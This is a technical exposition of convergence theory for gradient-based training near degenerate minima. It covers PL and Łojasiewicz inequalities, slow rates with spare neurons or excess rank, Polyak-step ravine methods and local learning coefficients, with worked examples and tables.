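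PL does not hold everywhere for A, because at the origin the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle, which arises because the hyperbola of minimisers has two separate branches. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about linear networks in general, where PL holds globally only if the network is not overparameterised.

### Convexity does not come back

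The determinant of A's Hessian, a²b² − (2ab − 1)², confirms that one eigenvalue is negative wherever ab > 1. It factorises as

(1 − ab)(3ab − 1)

The Hessian's determinant and both its eigenvalues are positive when ab is between 1/3 and 1. The run in the table stayed in the region ab > 1 throughout, and the eigenvalues at its starting point are 4.48 and −0.12.

The negative curvature does no harm because it lies almost along the hyperbola, while the gradient is almost perpendicular to the curve. PL constrains only the size of the gradient, so it can hold where the loss is not convex.

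Liu and colleagues prove a non-convexity result that covers many models. The loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of an exact fit where J is not zero, provided at least one output has a matrix of second derivatives of rank above 2n. Residuals take both signs close to an exact fit, and for at least one sign the rank of JᵀJ is too low to cancel the negative curvature from the residual part of the Hessian. The result doesn't cover loss A, because the model ab has a matrix of second derivatives of rank 2, and 2n is also 2. The non-convexity of loss A follows directly from the determinant of its Hessian.

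### Wide networks

So far the argument has started near a known exact fit. Liu and colleagues instead assume conditions on a ball around the starting point. Suppose J has norm at most K and PL holds with constant μ throughout that ball. If its radius is at least 2K‖r₀‖/μ, where r₀ is the vector of initial residuals, then the ball contains an exact fit, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to one at a linear rate.

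In the run above, a² + b² lies between 3.19 and 5.71 within 0.3 of the starting point (2, 0.6), so we can take K = 2.39 and μ = 3.19. The required radius is then 2 × 2.39 × 0.2 / 3.19, or just under 0.3. The theorem therefore guarantees an exact fit within 0.3 of the start, without our having to solve ab = 1.

For neural networks with smooth activations and random initial weights, Liu and colleagues show that the hypothesis holds if the layers are wide enough. At the initial weights, the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is typically a positive number λ₀. In a ball of radius R around them, the second derivatives of each output are of order at most R³ˡ/√m, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and l is the number of hidden layers. J therefore changes less across the ball as m grows, and for large enough m the smallest eigenvalue stays above a chosen μ < λ₀ throughout the ball.

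Up to logarithmic factors, the width this proof needs is of order

n / (μ⁶ˡ⁺² (λ₀ − μ)²)

With two hidden layers, the exponent of μ is 14, so halving a μ that is already small multiplies the required width by roughly 16,000. This width is sufficient, but the proof does not show that narrower networks fail.

Liu and colleagues also analyse models that cannot quite fit their data. If PL holds only where the loss exceeds some ε, gradient descent still converges at a linear rate until the loss reaches ε.

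### What the width assumption leaves unexplained

PL holds near any exact fit where J has rank n, however narrow the network. Large width keeps J nearly constant, which guarantees that a random start already lies in a region where PL holds.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training *lazy* when the parameters move so little that the model behaves like its linear approximation at the start of training. Multiplying a model's output by a large constant can cause this, because tiny parameter changes are then enough to fit the data. In the paper's analysis, lazy training converges linearly even for underparameterised models, though not necessarily to a global minimum. A linear rate in this regime is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary networks learn.

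*A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* lists similar restrictions in earlier convergence proofs, including infinite width, infinitesimal steps and special initial weights. It also cites evidence that networks in the lazy regime learn features poorly and generalise worse. Liu and colleagues point out that a linear rate does not require a nearly constant JJᵀ. If a smooth function whose slope stays away from zero is applied to the output of a wide network, JJᵀ can change greatly while PL still holds. But their proof still derives PL from the nearly linear network underneath.

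Without large width, PL can fail even near a global minimum. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that, for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with slightly more neurons than the target network, PL fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimum at which the loss is differentiable. This fits the cubic growth that Zhou and colleagues found when two neurons tilt away from a shared target, since quadratic growth fails there too.

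Deep linear networks show that exact answers at finite width are possible. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, study such networks with a squared penalty on the weights. They require only that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The error bound then holds around all critical points unless the penalty strengths satisfy a specific equation with one of the target's singular values. Their failing example, reduced to two parameters, is

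(ab − λ)² + λ(a² + b²) = a²b² + λ(a − b)² + λ²

The minimum is at the origin. Along a = b, the excess loss is a⁴ and the gradient is proportional to the cube of the distance to the origin. The penalty makes the minimum loss positive, so this is not a zero-loss problem, but it fails in the same way, because the Hessian has a flat direction that contains no other minima.

### Newton-type methods

The inverse Hessian in Newton's method grows without bound near a singular minimum, but this happens to do no harm on loss A because the factor 1 − ab in the determinant cancels against the gradient. Each Newton step multiplies both parameters by 2ab/(3ab − 1). Starting from (2, 0.6), the prediction goes from 1.2 to 1.0225 and then to 1.0004, which is quadratic convergence.

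That cancellation is not guaranteed. Rebjock and Boumal use the loss ½(x² + 1)y², which has the Morse-Bott property along the line y = 0. Its Hessian has determinant y²(1 − 3x²), which is zero at x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 even away from the line. From a point with y = 0.01 and x just below that value, one Newton step can land about 67 units from the line. The step is huge because Newton's method divides the gradient's small component in the nearly flat direction by an even smaller curvature.

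*Cubic regularisation* prevents this. Each step minimises a quadratic model of the loss plus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step length. Under PL and a Lipschitz Hessian, Rebjock and Boumal prove that the distance to S converges quadratically, even if the subproblems are solved only approximately. Nesterov and Polyak had earlier proved a slower superlinear rate under PL, and others had proved a quadratic rate under the error bound, assuming exact steps. The equivalence theorem shows that these results have essentially the same hypothesis.

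*Trust-region* methods minimise the quadratic model within a ball of radius Δ around the current point. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the exact minimiser of the model lies on the boundary of the ball. For loss A, the exact step from any point with ab > 1 therefore has length Δ, however close the point is to the hyperbola. Rebjock and Boumal show the same behaviour for (x² + y² − 1)², whose minima form a circle, and conclude that exact steps can carry the iterates away from the set of minima. Exact steps cannot do this close to a minimum with a positive definite Hessian.

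Steps that minimise the model only approximately work better. The *Cauchy step* minimises it only along the gradient, and under PL it gives linear convergence to S. Practical codes often use *truncated conjugate gradients*, which start from the Cauchy step and improve on it. Rebjock and Boumal observed superlinear convergence with this method and proved it in later work. *A MINRES-based Linesearch Algorithm for Nonconvex Optimization with Non-positive Curvature Detection* (2026) proves fast local convergence to non-isolated minima for another Newton-type method, under a Łojasiewicz inequality.

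### Momentum

*Nesterov's accelerated gradient method* first moves a little further in the direction of the previous step and then takes a gradient step from there. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions*, prove that near a minimum where PL holds it attains the best rate known for positive definite Hessians. They assume only two continuous derivatives. Let λ and μ be the largest and smallest positive Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum. With step size 4/(3λ + μ) and momentum

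(√(3λ + μ) − 2√μ) / (√(3λ + μ) + 2√μ)

the error shrinks per step by a factor arbitrarily close to 1 − 2√μ/√(3λ + μ). The best factor for gradient descent is (λ − μ)/(λ + μ). If μ is a hundredth of λ, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 38 steps with momentum and 230 without. The zero eigenvalues do not slow either method.

Their proof splits the motion into a part along S and a part perpendicular to it. Along S, the Hessian vanishes and only the momentum acts, so the velocity along S decays geometrically. In the perpendicular directions, the Hessian is positive definite, and the iteration behaves as it would on a quadratic loss.

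Earlier work showed that momentum cannot improve the worst-case convergence rate over the class of globally PL functions with Lipschitz gradients. This is compatible with Feng and Yuan's rate, which holds only near S, where a continuous Hessian makes the loss almost quadratic in the directions normal to S.

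## Convergence when the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic

The loss x⁴ is zero only at x = 0, where its second derivative is also zero. Its slope is 4x³, so the squared slope equals 16x² times the loss. The factor 16x² tends to zero at the minimum, so PL fails. Gradient descent with a small constant step size η still converges, but each step reduces x by a fraction 4ηx², which shrinks as x does. From x = 1 with η = 0.1, it takes about 1.25 million steps to reach x = 0.001.

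### From an exponent to a rate

A loss satisfies the *Łojasiewicz inequality* with exponent α near an exact fit if some constant c > 0 gives

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ c L(θ)^α

at all nearby points. PL is the case α = 1/2. Near an exact fit the loss is below 1, so a larger α makes the right-hand side smaller and the condition weaker. If the loss is the q-th power of the distance to the minimum, its slope is q times the loss to the power 1 − 1/q. Cubic growth therefore gives α = 2/3 and quartic growth gives α = 3/4.

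The exponent determines a rate. Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which is at most −c²L^(2α). Dividing by L^(2α) and integrating gives, for α > 1/2,

L(t) ≤ (L₀^(−(2α−1)) + (2α − 1)c²t)^(−1/(2α−1))

For large t, the bound falls like t^(−1/(2α − 1)). At α = 1/2, the same calculation gives the exponential bound L₀e^(−c²t).

| α | Growth with distance s | Bound on the loss | Further training needed to cut the bound a hundredfold |
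|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | s² | exponential | a fixed extra time |
| 2/3 | s³ | t⁻³ | 4.6 times as long |
| 3/4 | s⁴ | t⁻² | 10 times as long |
| 1 | slower than any power | t⁻¹ | 100 times as long |

Gradient descent with a small enough step size converges at the same rates, with t replaced by η times the number of steps, because each step lowers the loss by at least ½η‖∇L‖².

The exponent α also limits how far the parameters travel. The length of their path is the integral of ‖∇L‖ over time, which is at most L₀^(1−α)/(c(1 − α)). This is finite for every α below 1, so the flow converges to a single exact fit. At α = 1 the bound is infinite, so it does not guarantee that the flow converges to a point.

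The inequality guarantees only a minimum speed, and a run may be much faster. The speed of a typical run depends on whether it ends at a point where the slow rate applies.

### Loss B: a slow point that typical runs miss

For loss B, the squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. Since a² + b² ≥ 2|ab| and |ab| = √(2B),

‖∇B‖² ≥ 4√2 · B^(3/2)

This is the Łojasiewicz inequality with α = 3/4, and it holds everywhere, including at the crossing. The two sides are equal only when |a| = |b|. The inequality guarantees that the loss decays at least as fast as t⁻².

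Gradient flow on B follows da/dt = −ab² and db/dt = −a²b, and it conserves D = a² − b². Suppose |a| ≥ |b| and write u = b². Then du/dt = −2u(u + D), which has an explicit solution. If D = 0,

u(t) = 1/(1/u₀ + 2t)

and the loss ½u² falls like 1/(8t²). If D > 0,

u/(u + D) = (b₀²/a₀²) e^(−2Dt)

and the loss eventually falls like e^(−2Dt). The flow then ends at distance √D from the origin, where the Hessian's positive eigenvalue is D.

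The table gives the loss for three starting points (a, b).

| Time t | (1, 1) | (1, 0.99) | (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 50 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 500 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |

Only the start (1, 1) leads to the crossing. The start (1, 0.99) has D ≈ 0.02 and behaves almost identically until t ≈ 1/(2D) ≈ 25. Its loss then falls exponentially and by t = 500 is about a million times smaller than the loss from (1, 1). Convergence therefore slows smoothly as the start approaches the line |a| = |b|.

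If a and b are initialized as independent standard Gaussians, the probability that |a| = |b| is zero, but |a² − b²| is below 0.02 in about 3.6% of runs. Almost every run converges exponentially, but those with small |a² − b²| do so slowly and dominate the mean loss, which therefore falls only polynomially, roughly like log(t)/t³.

Finite steps do not quite conserve D, because each step of gradient descent multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²a²b². Starting from (1, 0.9) with η = 0.1, D shrinks by about 4% over the whole run, so treating it as constant is still a good approximation.

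### Spare neurons: slow from almost every start

When a network has more neurons than its target function needs, almost every run ends at a point where the slow rate applies. This is because, as Zhou and colleagues found, the loss grows as δ³ when two students tilt by an angle δ to opposite sides of a teacher neuron w*. In their model, a student with weight vector w outputs |p·x|, where p = ‖w‖w. Let w* have length 1, and choose the two students so that p₁ + p₂ = w*.

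On any input where p₁·x and p₂·x have the same sign, the students' outputs add up to |w*·x| and the error is zero. The signs differ only in a thin wedge of inputs. A Gaussian input falls in that wedge with probability 2δ/π, and the error there is of order δ. The loss is therefore of order δ² · δ = δ³, and the integral gives about 0.21δ³. A single student's loss is about ½δ², so at δ = 0.01 it is 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the pair.

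Zhou and colleagues bound the gradient from below by finding a direction g that moves each student neuron towards its share of a nearby teacher neuron and satisfies ∇L·g ≥ L. It follows that ‖∇L‖ ≥ L/‖g‖. They bound ‖g‖ by a constant, which gives α = 1 and a loss that falls like 1/T after T steps. The result covers any number of teacher neurons, and its constant does not depend on the number of student neurons. It applies only once the loss is below a threshold, and they guarantee that a random start meets this threshold only when the number of student neurons is exponential in the input dimension.

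Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, found the exact rate for one teacher neuron. Their student is a sum of m ReLU neurons, ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₘ·x), the target is ReLU(v·x), and the loss is an average over Gaussian inputs. They also use a descent direction, but theirs points to an exact fit close to the current parameters, in which each student neuron keeps its present share of v. The distance to that fit is at most of order L^(1/3), so the gradient is at least of order L/L^(1/3) = L^(2/3). With α = 2/3, the table above gives a rate of T⁻³.

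Xu and Du also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow, so from a small random start the loss with two or more students falls like t⁻³ and no faster. With one student it falls exponentially. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes time of order log(1/ε) with one student and ε^(−1/3) with two or more.

### The three phases of training

Xu and Du's proof follows gradient descent from short random weight vectors through three phases.

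1. **Alignment.** The neurons start at angles between 60° and 120° to v. They turn towards v while they are still short, and by the end of the phase their components along v differ by at most a factor of two.
2. **Growth.** The aligned neurons lengthen together. The part of v that their sum does not yet cover shrinks by a factor of about 1 − mη/2 per step.
3. **Slow convergence.** The sum of the neurons nearly equals v, and what remains is the small differences in direction between them. These produce the T⁻³ rate.

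The case of two mirror-image students shows where the power comes from. Let v have length 1 and let the students be ½v + λv⊥ and ½v − λv⊥, where v⊥ is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Their sum is already right, so only λ has to shrink. For small λ the loss is about 4λ³/(3π), and gradient flow gives

dλ/dt ≈ −(2/π)λ²

Hence λ ≈ π/(2t) and the loss is about π²/(6t³), or 1.6/t³. If the students start with the wrong length along v, that error decays exponentially and soon becomes negligible.

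The loss falls exponentially, rather than at the slow rate, if all students initially point along v or are all identical. A Gaussian initialization has probability zero of satisfying either condition. The identical case is also unstable, because small differences between the students' directions away from v grow exponentially. For all other starts, Xu and Du show that the total difference between the students' components perpendicular to v cannot shrink faster than 1/t, and that the loss is at least a constant times the cube of that difference.

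Training also has to avoid the kink that averaging leaves where a neuron's weights are all zero, because the second derivatives of the loss grow like ‖v‖/‖wᵢ‖ as neuron i shrinks. Xu and Du prove that every neuron's length stays between ‖v‖/(4m) and 4‖v‖/m in the third phase. The proof needs the improved gradient bound with α = 2/3, which makes the gradient fall like 1/T² and so keeps the neurons' total movement finite and small. With α = 1, the bound would fall only like 1/T, and it would not limit the total movement because the sum of 1/T diverges.

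The theorem requires initial weights of order m^(−4226) relative to v. For two students this is about 10⁻¹²⁷², far below the smallest number a computer normally represents. The evidence that the rate applies in practice comes from Xu and Du's simulations, which used initial weights of scale 0.1 and step size 0.05. For every m they tried above 1, the loss fell far more slowly than with one student, and the fitted power of time drifted towards −3. The drift is very slow because the constant in front of t⁻³ also affects the fit. A cleaner test is the ratio of the loss at time t to the loss at time 2t, which should approach 8.

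The power depends on the activation function. With a smooth activation, two students tilted in opposite directions make an error of order δ² on most inputs, so the loss is of order δ⁴ and, by the table, should decay as t⁻². Xu and Du cite simulations in which Richert and colleagues found this rate for the error function.

On a finite training set, the T⁻³ rate holds down to very small losses but not in the limit. If no training example falls in the wedge between the two students, their opposite tilts cause no error, and the loss is an ordinary quadratic function of w₁ + w₂, which satisfies PL. With N Gaussian examples, the expected number in the wedge drops below one when the tilt δ falls below about π/(2N). For N = 10,000 this threshold is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, where the averaged ReLU loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

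### Matrix factorisation with excess rank

In symmetric matrix factorisation, M is a symmetric d-by-d matrix of rank r with no negative eigenvalues. The task is to write M as YYᵀ, where Y is a d-by-k matrix, by minimising the sum of squared entries of YYᵀ − M. In practice r is usually unknown, so one picks a k that is likely to be larger than r.

The smallest example has M = diag(1, 0), which has rank 1. With k = 1 and Y = (p, q)ᵀ, the loss is (p² − 1)² + 2p²q² + q⁴, and near p = 1 the middle term makes it grow quadratically in q. With k = 2 and Y = diag(1, q), the middle term vanishes and the loss is exactly q⁴. Gradient descent started on this line stays on it and converges as slowly as it does on x⁴. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses an example with the same ranks to show that PL fails and that gradient descent with fixed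 steps converges sublinearly.

This happens at every exact fit, because the spare columns always leave (d − r)(k − r) flat directions along which the loss grows quartically. With d = 100, r = 2 and k = 4, there are 196 such directions in a 400-dimensional parameter space. *Stability properties of gradient flow dynamics for the symmetric low-rank matrix factorization* (2024) proves that under gradient flow the part of the product that matches M converges exponentially, while the excess part vanishes like 1/t. The example also has the 1/t rate, since q² falls like 1/(8t).

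Small random initialization delays the slow phase but does not remove it. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023) proves that gradient descent from such an initialization first converges quickly to an error that depends on the initialization's size, and then converges no faster than sublinearly. The proof requires k to be much larger than r.

Loss B is also a matrix factorisation, with the 1-by-1 target 0, but its two factors are separate parameters. If they are tied together (a = b = x), B becomes ½x⁴ and convergence is slow from every start. When they are separate, almost every start has a² ≠ b² and converges exponentially, at a rate 2|a² − b²| that depends on the start. If both starting values are ten times smaller, the rate is a hundred times smaller. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly)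 linearly under fourth-order growth*, report similar behaviour in larger factorisation problems with separate factors, where gradient descent can keep a linear rate, but an extremely slow one if the start is small.

A degenerate exact fit therefore slows typical runs only if those runs converge to it. In B, the degenerate point is isolated within the zero-loss set, and typical runs of gradient flow do not converge to it. But with spare neurons or excess rank, every exact fit that training normally reaches is degenerate.

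### Longer steps

Gradient descent is slow on x⁴ because the step size is constant. Polyak proposed the step size L/‖∇L‖², which requires knowing that the minimum loss is zero (otherwise the formula uses L minus its minimum in place of L). On x⁴ the update subtracts x⁴/(4x³) = x/4, so each step multiplies x by 3/4. Going from x = 1 to x = 0.001 takes about 24 steps, compared with 1.25 million at the constant step size. The Polyak step size here is 1/(16x²), so it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

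This breaks down when a steep direction is present as well. Consider the loss ½y² + x⁴:

- If y is much larger than x², the first term dominates, the Polyak step size is about ½, and y halves while x barely moves.
- If y is much smaller than x², the step size is large, and it throws y back out to a larger value.

So y tends to hover around x². The step size is then of order 1, and x moves as slowly as it would with a constant step size.

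The remedy is to take short steps until y is tiny compared with x², and only then a long one. From (x, y) = (0.1, 0.1), ten steps of size ½ reduce y to about 0.0001 and x to 0.084. One Polyak step, of size 8.8, then takes x to 0.063 and y to about −0.0008, and more short steps shrink y again. The benefit grows as x shrinks. At x = 0.001, one Polyak step reduces x as much as about 194,000 steps of size ½.

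In general, y has to fall to the order of x³ before a long step, which then raises it back to the order of x. The number of short steps in each round is therefore proportional to log(1/x), and the number of rounds needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to log(1/ε). The total is of order log²(1/ε) gradient evaluations.

### The ravine

Davis and colleagues prove this count for a wide class of losses. They replace the line y = 0 in the example with a curved surface called the *ravine*, which passes through the exact fit and is tangent there to the kernel of the Hessian. The loss grows quadratically with distance from the ravine. One can construct a ravine by splitting the coordinates near the fit into kernel directions u and perpendicular directions v, then finding, for each u, the v at which the derivatives of the loss with respect to v vanish. The Hessian is positive definite in the v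 directions, so the implicit function theorem gives a smooth solution. For the loss x⁴ + 10(y − x²)², the ravine is the parabola y = x².

The loss then splits into its value at the nearest point of the ravine plus a remainder. Short gradient steps shrink the remainder at a linear rate. A Polyak step then moves the parameters along the ravine and reduces the distance to the zero-loss set by a constant factor.

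The theorem assumes that the loss along the ravine grows like a fixed power q of the distance to the zero-loss set. The Łojasiewicz exponent is then (q − 1)/q, as for a pure power. For quartic growth, it is enough that the loss is smooth and grows at least quartically away from the zero-loss set, and that the Hessian has the same rank at all nearby exact fits. B violates the rank condition at the origin, the only exact fit where its Hessian vanishes. The guarantee is also local, so gradient descent must start close to the zero-loss set.

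The method uses the minimum loss to compute its Polyak steps. If only a lower bound on the minimum is known, a version that repeatedly improves the bound needs on the order of log³(1/ε) gradients. If the model can fit its data exactly, the minimum is zero, so the simpler version without bound updates applies.

Davis and colleagues verified these conditions for two of the problems above. One is *matrix sensing*, where the data are m linear measurements of M instead of its entries. Their result assumes the measurements nearly preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most k + r. The other is the single neuron with exactly two students, whose loss grows cubically along the ravine w₁ + w₂ = v. Their proof does not cover three or more students.

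Their experiments compared the alternating method with gradient descent at a constant step size and with Polyak steps alone.

- For matrix sensing they used d = 100, r = 2 and k = 4, and ran 50 rounds of 300 short steps and one long step.
- For the single neuron they used 100 input dimensions and two students, with 50 rounds of 100 short steps.

In both cases the two simpler methods converged sublinearly and the alternating method converged nearly linearly, with long steps that grew exponentially. Other researchers have obtained linear convergence in matrix sensing by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of YᵀY + λI for a suitable λ, which enlarges the steps in the directions where Y is small. Unlike the alternating method, that approach relies on the structure of the problem.

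### A shorter proof for convex losses

The original proof has to track the iterates relative to a curved ravine. In *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2026) avoid this by assuming that the loss is convex near the minimum and that the minimum is isolated. The loss must also have four continuous derivatives, at least quartic growth, and a Hessian that is singular but not zero.

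They also replace the fixed schedule with a test. At each point the algorithm computes

R = L/‖∇L‖^(4/3)

R is constant at about 0.16 on a pure quartic such as x⁴, but on a quadratic it tends to zero as x approaches the minimum. The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step while R is below a threshold τ, and a Polyak step once R reaches τ.

For a convex loss, the Polyak step reduces s², where s is the distance to the minimum, by at least L²/‖∇L‖². If R ≥ τ, this reduction is at least τ^(3/2)√L. If also L ≥ m₀s⁴, it is at least τ^(3/2)√m₀ · s², so the step cuts the distance by at least a constant factor. While R is below τ, the component of the gradient perpendicular to the kernel shrinks at a linear rate, which soon raises R to τ. The method again needs on the order of log²(1/ε) gradient evaluations in total.

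Convexity also keeps the ravine close to the kernel. It forces certain third derivatives to vanish, so at distance u along the kernel the ravine is only of order u³ away from it. In the non-convex example ½(v + u²)² + u⁴, the ravine is the parabola v = −u², which curves away too fast for the proof to apply. The algorithm still reached a distance of 10⁻⁶ in 80 iterations on this example, compared with 66 for a related convex function.

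These assumptions exclude the problems that motivated the method, because the exact fits of an overparameterised model are usually not isolated and the loss around them is usually not convex. The evidence for those problems is numerical. Davis and Drusvyatskiy report the following numbers of iterations needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

| Problem | Test on R | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ + 10(y − x²)² and similar | 605 | 2,550 |
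| Matrix sensing with excess rank | 5,418 | 11,055 |
| Single neuron, two students | 115 | 320 |

The settings of both methods were tuned by grid search for each problem, and the best threshold τ ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. An untuned run could do considerably worse. Both methods use exact gradients of the whole loss, so neither theorem applies to training on random batches of examples.

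## Measuring degeneracy that the Hessian cannot see

The losses ½y² and ½y² + x⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and 0, so counting zero eigenvalues cannot distinguish them. But ½y² is minimised along the whole line y = 0, while ½y² + x⁴ has a single minimum, which gradient descent approaches slowly. Comparing the Hessian's kernel with the tangent space of the zero-loss set does distinguish them, but it requires knowing that set and does not measure how flat the loss is in kernel directions outside the tangent space. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with singular Hessians, measures this flatness by how fast the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls.

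### Why quadratic volume estimates fail

Bayesian statistics weights each parameter setting by how well it fits the data. With N independent training examples and an average loss L per example, the weight is e^(−NL(θ)) times a prior density, provided the loss is a negative log-probability. The *Bayesian posterior* is the probability distribution with these weights. The usual estimate of their integral near a minimum is *Laplace's approximation*, which keeps only the quadratic part of the loss:

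∫ e^(−NL(θ)) dθ ≈ (2π/N)^(p/2) / √(det H)

det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the estimate infinite. A tiny eigenvalue can also make it far too large. For the loss x⁴ + ½κx² with κ = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000, the estimate is about 25, but the integral is about 0.18, because the quartic term limits x to a much narrower range than the quadratic term would alone.

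The same approximation underlies the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which compares models by their fit plus a penalty of (p/2) log N. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) explains that this penalty can select the wrong model when the Hessian is singular. The correct penalty replaces p/2 with a number λ that depends on the shape of the loss around its minima.

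### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters near an exact fit whose loss is below ε. If the loss is *analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*. A smaller λ means a more degenerate minimum. Watanabe's original coefficient is the smallest λ over all the minima. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed λ as a complexity measure for neural networks. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of bits it takes to specify a parameter setting with half the excess loss.

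The table gives the area where each loss is below ε, within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(x² + y²) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 1 |
| ½y² + x⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3/4 | 1 |
| ½y² | 0.057 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1/2 | 1 |
| B = ½(ab)² | 0.30 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 1/2 | 2 |

The valley and the bowl have different values of λ. For the one-parameter loss x⁴, the interval where the loss is below ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Adding ½y² to the loss increases λ by 1/2, as does every direction of quadratic growth. A positive definite Hessian therefore gives λ = p/2, the coefficient in the BIC.

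A Morse-Bott minimum has λ equal to half the Hessian's rank and no logarithmic factor. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves this for networks with polynomial activations wherever the Jacobian has its maximal rank k. Near such a point, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into the sum of the squares of k coordinates, up to constant factors. Loss A therefore has λ = 1/2 everywhere on its hyperbola.

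This result limits what we can learn from λ about the training loss itself. For almost every set of targets, J has rank n at every exact fit of a smooth model with p > n, so λ = n/2 at all of them. Watanabe's theory instead uses the loss averaged over all possible inputs, for which λ can differ between exact fits.

When the loss is a product of powers, λ is the smallest z at which the integral of L^(−z) diverges. For loss B at the crossing, the integral factors into an integral of |a|^(−2z) and an integral of |b|^(−2z). Both diverge at z = ½, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The area of the region in the square where the loss is below ε is exactly 4t(1 + log(1/t)), with t = √(2ε). At other points on the axes λ is also 1/2 but m is 1, so the scaling at the crossing differs only by the logarithm. B and x⁴ have the same Łojasiewicz exponent at the origin but different λ, and λ does not determine the worst-case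 convergence rate.

Graziani's example a²b is a one-unit network with a squared activation, and with target 0 its loss is ½a⁴b². The loss grows quadratically away from the axis b = 0, where λ = 1/2, but quartically away from the axis a = 0, where λ = 1/4.

For other two-parameter polynomials, one can often read λ from the exponents. Each term xⁱyʲ gives a point (i, j) and the quadrant above and to the right of it. The diagonal i = j enters the convex hull of these quadrants at a point (δ, δ), and λ = 1/δ provided the coordinates suit the loss. For ½y² + x⁴, the diagonal crosses the boundary segment from (4, 0) to (0, 2) at δ = 4/3, so λ = 3/4.

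Unsuitable coordinates can give the wrong λ, as loss A shows. Around (1, 1), with a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v, the loss is ½(u + v + uv)². Its lowest-order terms give δ = 1 and hence λ = 1, twice the true value, because the coordinates u and v do not follow the hyperbola ab = 1. The coordinate v + u/(1 + u) does, but its power series has infinitely many terms. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that finitely many terms always suffice to find λ, and they give an algorithm that computes it exactly for any two-parameter polynomial with rational coefficients.

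λ is harder to determine for larger models. Upper bounds exist for networks with one hidden layer, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a formula for λ at nonsingular points of the zero-loss set can give values far from the known ones. λ can be much smaller at the set's singular points, which are the hardest to analyse.

### The Hessian's rank is at most 2λ

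*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that at any local minimum of an analytic loss, the Hessian's rank r is at most 2λ. A change of coordinates near the minimum splits the excess loss into u₁² + … + uᵣ² plus a non-negative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. Dropping the remainder cannot raise the loss, so it cannot shrink the low-loss region or increase λ. The remaining sum of r squares has λ = r/2, so the original loss has λ ≥ r/2.

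For squared residuals, λ also has an upper bound, λ ≤ (p + r)/4, which Graziani uses. In the p − r directions without positive curvature, the residuals change at second order or slower, so the loss grows at most quartically and each of these directions adds at most 1/4 to λ. Both ½y² + x⁴ and loss B reach this bound at the origin.

Muta and Imaizumi work out the values for *reduced-rank regression*, which fits a linear map as a product UV of two smaller matrices. They use 3 inputs, 10 outputs and a middle layer of width 2, which gives 26 parameters, and a target of rank 1. The loss averages over all inputs. They compare three exact fits:

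| Rank of U | Rank of V | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |

The bound is strict when U and V both have rank 1. The spare column of U and the spare row of V are then zero, and their product adds a term like ‖s‖²‖t‖² to the loss, where s has 9 entries and t has 2. This is a larger version of loss B. The term is fourth order, so it does not appear in the Hessian, but it adds 1 to λ because most of the volume where the term is small has both entries of t small.

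By the count of zero eigenvalues, this point (14 zeros) is more degenerate than the one where U has rank 2 (12 zeros), but λ is 7 at both. Exact fits with U of rank 2 lie arbitrarily close to this point, so every ball around it contains small balls around some of those fits. λ at this point therefore cannot exceed λ at those fits.

Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ to decide which small eigenvalues to treat as zero. In their tests on networks with the smooth activation GELU, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. Their tests on ReLU networks did not clearly support this bound, and the theorem does not cover those networks because they are not analytic.

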